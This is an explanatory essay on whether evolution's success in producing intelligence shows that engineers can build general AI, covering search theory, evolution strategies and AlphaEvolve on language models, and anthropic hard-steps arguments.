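The result depends entirely on the scoring. If every string except the correct one scores zero, a wrong guess rules out only that string. Every method then has to try strings one by one, which takes about 2⁹⁹ guesses on average if none are repeated, and the mathematician has no advantage over a monkey that keeps track of its guesses. Direction helps only if the scores give information about where the answer lies, or if the searcher has knowledge from another source. For example, a person could do better by knowing that whoever hid the string likes to encode birthdays. Theory often gives engineers this kind of outside knowledge.

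Real landscapes lie between these extremes, with slopes in some places and flat stretches in others. A toy estimate by Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, illustrates how much the flat stretches could slow evolution. Raj assumes that a better design always lies within *R* bits of the current one and that evolution has to try all 2ᴿ variants to find it. With *R* = 30, a billion agents alive at a time, and 400 million bits to find, evolving a learner as capable as a person takes about 170 million years. That looks realistic, but it depends heavily on *R*, which nobody has measured. Raj chose 30 so that 2ᴿ would roughly match the population size. With *R* = 20 the formula gives about 250,000 years, and with *R* = 40 it gives 130 billion.

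### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if every possible objective on a finite search space is equally likely, any two search methods that never repeat a guess perform equally well on average. Under that assumption, the scores already seen carry no information about the scores not yet seen, so a method can't use them to improve its next guess. Moving toward higher scores helps on some objectives and hurts on others, and these effects cancel out on average.

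This "no free lunch" theorem rests on a premise that almost never holds, so it does not refute the engineers' advantage. Nearly all of the objectives in the average are patternless tables of scores. For strings of 100 bits, such a table would have 10³⁰ entries, too many for anyone to write down. The problems people care about come from a world with regularities, where similar designs usually perform similarly. The theorem also measures only the number of guesses, not the amount of calculation that goes into choosing each one.

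A search method works well because it suits the problem, so an engineer who claims to search better than evolution needs to say which feature of the problem she is exploiting.

### What selection can find

In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay calculated how fast genomes gain information through selection in a model much like the string puzzle. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as the environment can support, and the lower-scoring half die. Without sex, the average genome gains at most about one correct bit per generation, however long it is. With sex, it can gain about as many bits per generation as the square root of its length, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

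Sex helps because it produces variation without lowering average fitness. Two parents with different good bits have children whose scores vary widely, like the number of heads in many coin tosses, and the spread grows with the square root of the genome's length. Culling the lower half therefore raises the average a lot. Mutation can't sustain that much variation, because most changes to a good genome are harmful, and a high mutation rate lowers the average faster than culling raises it. But MacKay's model assumes that each bit contributes to fitness separately. Sex helps less where genes work only in particular combinations, because shuffling breaks up those combinations.

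Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked in 2007 which behaviours selection can find in a reasonable time. He called a class of behaviours "evolvable" if a population can get close to any member of it, from any starting point, with a population size and number of generations that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem (for example, as *n*² rather than 2ⁿ). In his model, the only feedback selection receives is how well a variant performs on average. The following year, Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of "statistical-query" learning. A statistical-query learner receives approximate averages over many examples instead of individual examples. In the restricted kind, these averages measure only how well a proposed behaviour agrees with the ideal one.

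Some simple problems defeat this kind of learner. In one, there are 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. If the switches are set at random, a wrong guess about the group predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is off by only one switch. The scores therefore give no indication of which wrong guesses are closer, and selection does no better than random search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. A person who can see individual examples can treat each one as an equation and find the group with school algebra, using not many more than 100 examples, though a few wrongly recorded ones will ruin the method. It works because individual examples contain information that an average discards. Gradient descent usually works from averages too, and it also has great trouble with this problem.

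Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) calculated how long a population takes to find a new functional gene. In many landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when a fairly broad range of sequences would work. Evolution must have avoided such landscapes, or at least not depended on crossing them. The time grows only polynomially if the organism keeps producing fresh copies of a starting sequence a few mutations away from the target, as happens when a gene is repeatedly duplicated by accident. Evolution can then quickly solve problems close to ones it has already solved. This supports Moravec's view that evolution built complicated things in manageable steps, but it doesn't show how many duplicated starting points the route to human intelligence required, or how much luck it took to have them.

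### Why gradients are cheap

Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating a neural network's gradient, gives engineers a search tool that natural selection lacks. In the string puzzle, the careful searcher had to test each bit separately. Engineers could train a network the same way, by nudging each adjustable number and seeing whether the error falls, but a network with a billion numbers would need a billion tests for each step. Backpropagation finds which way to adjust all billion numbers with about as much computation as three tests.

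It can do this because a network's error comes from a long chain of simple operations, and calculus gives the slope of each one. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results. Then it works backwards from the error. It calculates how the error would change if the last layer's inputs changed, uses that to calculate the same thing for the layer before, and continues to the first layer. Every number in an early layer affects the error through the same later layers, so the computer works through those layers only once. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying its inputs by a grid of adjustable numbers. Running the layer forwards takes one such multiplication. Running it backwards takes two of about the same size, one to find the slopes for the layer's own numbers and one to find the slopes to pass to the layer before. The whole calculation therefore takes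 about three times as much work as running the network forwards, whatever the network's size.

Turing wanted his experimenter to use judgement to find the cause of a machine's weakness and choose a change likely to fix it. Backpropagation does something like this automatically, billions of times. An animal's death, by contrast, does not show which of its genes was to blame or how to alter it.

Gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which computes exact derivatives, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains. This is impossible when the score comes from a black box or changes in sudden jumps. Gradient descent also only adjusts the numbers in a structure that somebody has already chosen. Developers used it to train every well-known language model, but not to invent the type of network these models use.

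### When the objective misleads

Selecting for a better score can also lead a search away from its goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the exit. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit, so robots that got stuck there scored well. Only 3 of 40 runs solved this maze. Runs that chose the parent networks at random did about as well, with 4 of 40 solving it.

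They then stopped rewarding progress and instead gave a network a high score if its robot finished somewhere that earlier robots hadn't. This "novelty search" solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, although the exit played no part in the score. Once robots had finished in all the dead ends, a network could score well only if its robot went further.

Novelty search has an advantage only when the number of new things to do is limited. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the maze's outer wall, robots could keep earning credit for novelty by moving farther into empty space, and novelty search did little better than rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit. Many possible minds would also be new without being useful, so a search for general intelligence may have the same problem.

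Still, the maze example weakens Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that engineers could simulate evolution with much less computation by rewarding intelligence directly. If some of the other traits that animals evolved were steps toward intelligence, a search that skips them could get stuck before reaching it, like a maze search that ends up in a dead end close to the exit.

### Evolution strategies on language models

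Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models using a method called an evolution strategy (ES), with surprisingly good results. An ES makes copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the adjustable numbers in each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They compared ES with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on seven pretrained models with half a billion to 8 billion adjustable numbers. ES did best on all seven, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. On the smallest model, ES reached 14.4% accuracy,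 while neither standard method got above 0.5%. ES needed only 30 noisy copies of the model at each step, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousandth of the size.

ES resembles gradient descent more than natural selection, so this result is less of a victory for blind variation over directed search than it first appears. When the noise is small, a copy's score is roughly the original score plus the noise multiplied by the slope. If the computer multiplies each score by its noise and averages over many copies, the original score cancels out, because the noise is negative as often as positive, and the slope remains. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes ES as approximating a gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average ES update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows,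 provided that the landscape is smooth near the starting point and the noise shrinks fast enough. The proof concerns the average over infinitely many copies, so it doesn't explain why 30 should be enough.

Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies of the model at each step. It predicted text slightly better than a comparison model trained by backpropagation, scoring 3.40 bits per character-sized unit against 3.58 (lower is better), but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models had different designs, so the scores aren't a clean comparison of the training methods, and the difference in GPU-hours is more informative. The researchers did show that ES can train a network built entirely from whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary backpropagation struggles to do.

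Evolution strategies (ES) needs about a million copies to train a small model from nothing, but only 30 to improve a large one that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and counted how often this made a model better at a task. Improvements were very rare in small models but became steadily more common as models got larger, until good variants densely surrounded the original. They then tried true random search, making 5,000 random variants, keeping the best 50, and having those vote on each answer. This roughly matched ES and the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO for the same amount of training computation, though using 50 models means each answer takes 50 times as much computation. Some of the improvement also came from better formatting of answers rather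 than better reasoning.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar test on 18 models with school mathematics problems. Random noise produced lasting improvements in 12 of the models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 variants that initially looked best were still better on new questions.

Gan and Isola contrast the thicket with an untrained network, where good settings are so rare that random guessing is hopeless. Gradient descent had already moved the large models from that state into the thicket. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that ES needs fewer copies when the pretrained model is larger. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether blind search could have found intelligence unaided. They do suggest that once a directed search has done the hard part,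 pretraining, the choice of method for the rest matters much less.

ES may also cause more forgetting than GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with ES progressively lost earlier skills, and that their weights moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO. On a different task, however, Qiu and colleagues had found that ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did. The disagreement is unresolved, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* notes that nobody has verified that the large weight changes cause the forgetting.

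### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines selection with something much closer to design. It keeps a population of computer programs, prompts a language model to improve some of the better ones, runs and scores the results, and adds the best to the population. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the model's changes are "not random character flips". The model reads the parent program, along with any expert advice from the user, and proposes a change that makes sense as code. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required.

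Other groups soon built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open-source version, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the approach to the problem of placing as many 1s as possible in a grid without creating a forbidden pattern. Problems like this suit the method because good answers are hard to find but easy to check.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much evolution contributes to these successes. It compared ShinkaEvolve, a sophisticated open-source evolutionary system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, allowing each $20 per problem. The first method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. The second showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without crashing,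 whatever their scores, and asked for more. Neither method selected programs by score until the final choice. The second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

AlphaEvolve remained far ahead on at least one problem, how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It reached 593 and the simple methods only 438, though it probably had a much larger budget. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also disputes how strong the simple methods are, noting that they do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the domains tested. But it proposes another simple method, so its criticism gives little support to elaborate evolution.

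Gideoni and colleagues found that the choice of search space mattered more than the search method. On one problem, a bound in mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, every method they ran reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known way to pack 26 circles into a square in three out of three runs when its instructions contained such advice and in one out of three when they didn't.

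People still set up these searches. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first writes the instructions, the initial program and the scoring code. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) identifies a shortage of good ideas as a bottleneck in broader scientific problems, and adds a system that searches the literature for them. Selection helps, but these searches work mostly because people decide what to search and because the proposals already reflect a great deal of human knowledge.

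### Will people design the learning algorithm or search for it?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the usual analogy with evolution misplaces the automated search. That analogy compares gradient descent to evolution and the trained network to the brain. Byrnes instead compares the program that engineers write to the genome, and the network's training to a person's learning during life. In his version, evolution's only counterpart is the engineers, so he calls the process "intelligent design, not evolution".

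He thinks automated search is the best way to produce algorithms that are very complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Such a program has to capture a great deal of detail about what trucks look like, and it can be tested thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again, and testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer. People are good at finding simple principles, and automated search works badly when it can run only a few tests.

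Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate learning algorithms at once, trains each for a month, and keeps the best. Choosing one out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, so the search gains at most about 120 bits a year. That is enough to tune some settings, but not to invent a complicated algorithm from scratch. Combining the best candidates could gain information faster, as MacKay argued sexual reproduction does in evolution, but only if the parts of a learning algorithm contribute fairly independently to its performance, which seems doubtful.

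Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search would run slowly. If a network needs to sort a list and nobody planned for that, training may produce a convoluted method based on matrix multiplication, whereas a programmer would use the chip's built-in operations. He expects the slowdown to be many orders of magnitude. One commenter on the essay expected it to be well under a factor of ten, since engineers can choose a network design that suits their hardware and let training find the best algorithm that design allows.

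Another commenter objected that searches had already invented learning algorithms, citing work by John Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a basic technique for learning from delayed rewards. Byrnes replied that the search had found one formula containing at most 104 bits of information, which had to be placed inside human-written code that he guessed ran to thousands of lines. The researchers had also made sure that their search space contained known methods. Gideoni and colleagues later found much the same with mathematical bounds.

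The more serious reply is that training has already produced a learning algorithm that nobody designed. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but if a user gives it a few examples of a new task, it can often pick up the task without changing its adjustable numbers. Gradient descent produced that ability, and it had enough information to do so because every word of the training text provided a correction. Byrnes's shortage of bits applies to a search that gets one score per training run, not to gradient descent on text.

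Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 learns in some sense, but doubts that this is the kind of learning AGI needs. A person who takes up bicycle repair gradually builds a large body of connected knowledge, with each new idea resting on earlier ones. GPT-3 can combine what it already knows in new ways, but it retains nothing new once the conversation ends. Byrnes thinks a system has to keep changing its own stored knowledge to go further, which would make the human-written learning algorithm part of the AGI and not just the tool that produced it. His critics answered that a model could write what it learns into an external memory, or that training could produce a better way of updating the network than people had devised. One critic thought the slow progress of automatically discovered learning methods suggested that reaching AGI this way might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, not that it would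 never happen.

The eventuality claim does not much depend on who is right, because either route would lead to AGI, but the two routes rest on different evidence. Byrnes's route requires people to invent at least one more learning algorithm as important as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. He expects this because people have invented all the important ones so far. The other route requires gradient descent to keep making progress until it reaches open-ended learning, without stalling on a flat stretch or reaching a dead end. Byrnes allows that AGI might be only "a few more outer-loop searches away", though he doubts it.

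## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence is easy to find

Comparisons between engineers and evolution use evolution's success to judge how hard it is to produce intelligence. That works only if Earth is a fairly typical planet. If evolution nearly always fails to produce intelligence on other planets, its success here is a poor guide to the difficulty.

Any civilisation whose scientists study its origins will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that outcome was. Suppose that one in ten planets with life eventually produces a civilisation. The scientists of each civilisation dig up fossils and conclude that they evolved. If the odds were instead one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the figure Shulman and Bostrom chose for their extreme case, scientists in a universe large enough to contain any civilisations would reach the same conclusion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias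 that arises because observers only see worlds that contain observers.

The effect doesn't apply to everything that evolved. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, they would probably have found none. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of the planets where people evolve. After finding sonar on Earth, they should think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Applying the same reasoning to human intelligence would be a mistake, or would at least rely on a disputed assumption.

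### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that we exist is evidence of anything. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You are one of these people, you know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

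Under the **Self-Sampling Assumption** (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your "reference class", the group you count yourself among. Before you see the room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. So:

P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

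The **Self-Indication Assumption** (SIA) is the further claim that, other things equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. On this assumption, tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see the number, because it puts 100 times as many people in your position. Seeing a low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so the two factors cancel and the odds are even.

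SSA and SIA give very different results for the evolutionary argument. Under SSA, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence either way, because every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. We would then have to settle the question from the fossil record. Under SIA, a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many people in our position, so its odds rise by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a believer in SIA who had evidence of a trillion trillion to one against easy evolution should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not that hard.

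SIA is more reasonable than this makes it sound. Shulman's slides describe a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory on heads and 100 on tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. SIA treats existing like getting the call. Betting offers another argument for SIA, because if everybody in God's rooms bets on tails at even odds before seeing a number, a thousand people win when the coin lands tails and only ten lose when it lands heads. But people who don't get a call still exist and can notice that their phone didn't ring, whereas people who were never created can't notice anything. And the betting argument may show only that more money is at stake when the coin lands tails, rather than that tails is more likely.

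SIA also has consequences that few scientists would accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest initial credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it before consulting any astronomy. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which every planet has an absurdly large number of copies of itself "on other planes". SIA would make this theory very hard to refute because the copies are so numerous.

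SSA has problems of its own. It gives no rule for choosing the reference class, and the choice can change the answer. If your class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, SSA leaves heads and tails at even odds. SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. By the same calculation as in the coin toss, being among the first 200 billion makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely, so we should expect humanity to end fairly soon. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, by Bostrom, contains a stranger case, in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Being the first two of billions would be extremely unlikely, so under SSA they can conclude that Eve almost certainly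 won't get pregnant.

SIA exactly cancels the Doomsday argument, which is much of its appeal. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply to the physicist Ken Olum's defence of SIA. They argue that his defence fails, but that people who reject SIA can avoid the Doomsday conclusion in other ways.

Even SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It weights hypotheses by the number of observers who would have our observations, and we see an old planet and no aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, civilisations would mostly find themselves on younger planets. If it were common and spread between the stars, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore favours either a moderate difficulty or a barrier that stops civilisations from spreading after they arise, such as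 self-destruction or the impossibility of interstellar travel.

SIA also makes it much more likely that we are living in a computer simulation, since simulated people could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would be a separate reason to expect AI, because advanced AI would make such simulations easier to build. Readers who find that a strange reason to expect AI will probably not want to rely on SIA to conclude that intelligence is easy to find, either. The rest of this section mostly assumes SSA, under which facts about Earth's history still matter.

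### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. Intelligence therefore took about as long to evolve as the planet had available. Mutation and selection determine how long intelligence takes to evolve, and nuclear reactions in the Sun determine how long Earth stays habitable, so there is no obvious reason for the two periods to be similar.

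Carter considered how long intelligence typically takes to evolve if nothing cuts the process short. If it takes much less time than a planet has, most civilisations should appear early, and we should be surprised to find the Sun so old. If it takes about the same time, two unrelated processes happen to match, which is possible but unlikely in advance. If it takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and on the rare planet where intelligence does evolve before then, it will tend to appear late. We appeared late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very improbable on any given planet.

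His explanation was that the route to intelligence includes a few hard steps, transitions that would be expected to take longer than the planet remains habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) showed why we can't identify these steps by looking for the ones that took longest in the fossil record.

Hanson gives the example of someone picking five locks in a row by trial and error, without remembering which combinations they have tried. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the time spent on each lock would give a good idea of which was which. But suppose everyone who tries has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example, a successful picker takes 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the three hard ones take about the same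 time, although one is 100 times harder than another. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average picking time of a million years would look no different from these three.

The mathematics behind this is short. Take a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*, and a chain of *n* hard steps that have to happen in order. Because each step has such a long waiting time, its chance of happening in any particular million years is tiny and stays practically constant throughout the planet's life. If all *n* steps do happen, every possible set of dates for them is therefore about equally likely. We would get the same pattern by throwing *n* darts at random at a timeline of length *T* and numbering them from left to right. The last step comes before some time *t* only if all *n* darts land before *t*, and each dart does so with probability *t*/*T*. So:

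P(finished by *t*, given finished by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The waiting times have dropped out of the formula. All that matters is how many hard steps there were.

For Earth, *t* is about 4.5 billion years and *T* about 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 0.22. Shulman and Bostrom report 21% from Hanson's version of the model and treat seven as roughly the limit. That limit is soft, since events with a 22% chance are common. The probability doesn't fall below 5% until there are 14 steps. But with 100 steps it is about three in ten billion, so the model does rule out a history in which evolution needed a long series of extremely unlikely events.

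If *n* hard steps fall at random times within a habitable period of length *T*, the gaps they leave are of similar average length, including the gap after the last step, so the time remaining should be about *T*/(*n* + 1). Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.6 billion habitable years left, which suggests four hard steps. That was also Watson's (2008) best guess. Carter originally estimated one or two because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years in all.

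The more useful result for AI is that few hard steps probably occurred in recent evolutionary history. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other six should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. For the past 85 million years, which goes back to an early date for the first primates, the chance is about 11%. Shulman therefore infers in the slides that there has probably been no more than one hard step since primates appeared.

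A single hard step might be enough to make intelligence difficult to find, though, because the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A step between apes and people with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates.

The count also depends on the assumption that steps are permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that undo a step, for example by wiping out the only lineage that had taken it. On planets where intelligence appears despite this risk, the vulnerable steps tend to have happened in quick succession, with little time for disaster in between. Recent history could then contain more hard steps than the simple model allows. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this objection and thought it would be fairly weak at plausible rates of catastrophe,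 because a longer history also provides more chances to complete the steps.

Evolutionary dead ends are another complication. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over every niche and usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. Most planets would then never produce human-like intelligence. The few with a suitable design would have a history like ours, so we could not tell from the dates in that history that Earth had been lucky.

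### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Animals outside our line of descent, such as crows, provide better evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that our ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual signalling and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

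Tool use evolved several times, which would be very surprising if getting there from a worm's nervous system were extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that evolving the brains of crows and elephants from primitive nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

A critic can answer that different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can turn one into a general thinker by enlarging it. If a crow's brain works on principles that could never support human thought, its evolution is weak evidence about how easily human thought could evolve.

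Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where the neurons of certain sensory circuits form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do similar jobs in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the same part of the chicken's brain, the pallium, which includes the counterpart of our cortex. Outside the region related to the hippocampus, the types of excitatory neuron, which pass signals on, had mostly diverged from those of mammals. Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell, and found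 that birds and mammals share some cell types and differ in others.

This makes it more likely that similar arrangements evolved twice, and so that they are not very hard to evolve. But sensory circuits are a long way from general reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues also found that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen signals, with mammals and reptiles. Birds and mammals therefore both evolved their circuits using parts inherited from a common ancestor.

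Shared ancestry is a problem for the argument from clever animals. Eyes evolved many times, but the octopus, the fly and the human all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. Something equally inconspicuous in that ancestor's nervous system may have made large brains possible. If it took extraordinary luck to evolve, every clever animal on Earth has benefited from the same luck. The same applies to any event or condition on Earth that helped them all. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs might be an example, since birds and mammals both spread into the space it left.

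No octopus, crow or elephant has anything like human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence of a barrier than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Our species has become the dominant tool-user, and every other human species has died out. Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the worm onward. There may be a hard step between clever animals and people. Or the worm's nervous system may have been an unlikely development that was easy to extend afterwards.

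### How rare, and are there hard steps at all?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possible waiting times and updates it on the fossil dates. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence. They assumed they did not know even the order of magnitude of each waiting time, so they started by treating every factor of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years as equally likely.

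In their version with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), these assumptions alone give a 27% chance that a planet like Earth has better than a 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence. After the update, the 27% falls to about 0.2%, and more than 90% of the probability is on odds worse than one in a trillion.

Most of this result comes from the starting range of waiting times. A transition that took hundreds of millions of years almost certainly didn't have a typical waiting time of a few thousand, so the dates eliminate nearly all the short waiting times. They can't eliminate the long ones, because on a planet with observers a step with a waiting time of 10¹⁹ years looks just like one of 10¹¹. The remaining range covers roughly one factor of ten below Earth's lifetime and nine above it, and the researchers had given each factor equal weight. They acknowledge this and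 calculated how much narrower the range would have to be to avoid the conclusion. With three transitions, capping each waiting time at about 40 billion years still leaves only a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has better than a 1 in 10 chance of evolving intelligence. They consider such a cap unreasonably strict. Perhaps it is, but the dates alone show only that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. The stronger claim that it is "exceptionally rare" depends on how plausible one finds waiting times of quadrillions of years.

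An evolutionary transition might be very rare because it needs many independent changes to occur together. If it needs a particular combination of *N* two-way choices, and no partial combination is useful, selection does no better than random search, and the rate at which the transition occurs falls as 2⁻ᴺ. Human language might be such a case if, as some linguists think, it appeared suddenly. Other linguists think it evolved gradually, as the eye did.

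In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reject Carter's assumption that nothing in particular would have delayed intelligence if it were easy to evolve. They argue that conditions on Earth would have delayed it. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 to 59% of today's level, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably provided that for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, and there was almost none for roughly the first half of Earth's history.

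On this view, each transition may have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and we arrived late because those conditions took so long to develop. Mills and colleagues must still explain why transitions such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once, which is the other main reason to think them improbable. They suggest that other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a recognisable trace, or that the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out.

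They support the first explanation with the example of an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* acquired it independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

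Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and a good alternative explanation for the dates doesn't show that the steps were easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a simpler version of the oxygen argument, in which land vertebrates were impossible until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence was impossible until land vertebrates existed. These assumptions made fast transitions much more plausible, but still left over 60% of the probability on odds worse than one in a trillion. Much of that figure again comes from the starting range. Mills and colleagues have weakened the evidence for hard steps, so the answer depends even more on what one believed beforehand.

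Their account would tighten one limit, though. If the window for evolving human-level intelligence opened 400 million years ago and closes 1.1 billion years from now, we arrived 27% of the way through it. By the dart rule, two hard steps within that window would have only a 7% chance of being finished so early.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, tries to combine the two accounts. He keeps the hard steps but adds the hundreds of millions of years the planet took to respond to them. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, for instance, existed long before oxygen built up in the air. With these delays included, the model suggests only two or three hard steps. The two he argues for at most length, oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, both evolved long before brains.

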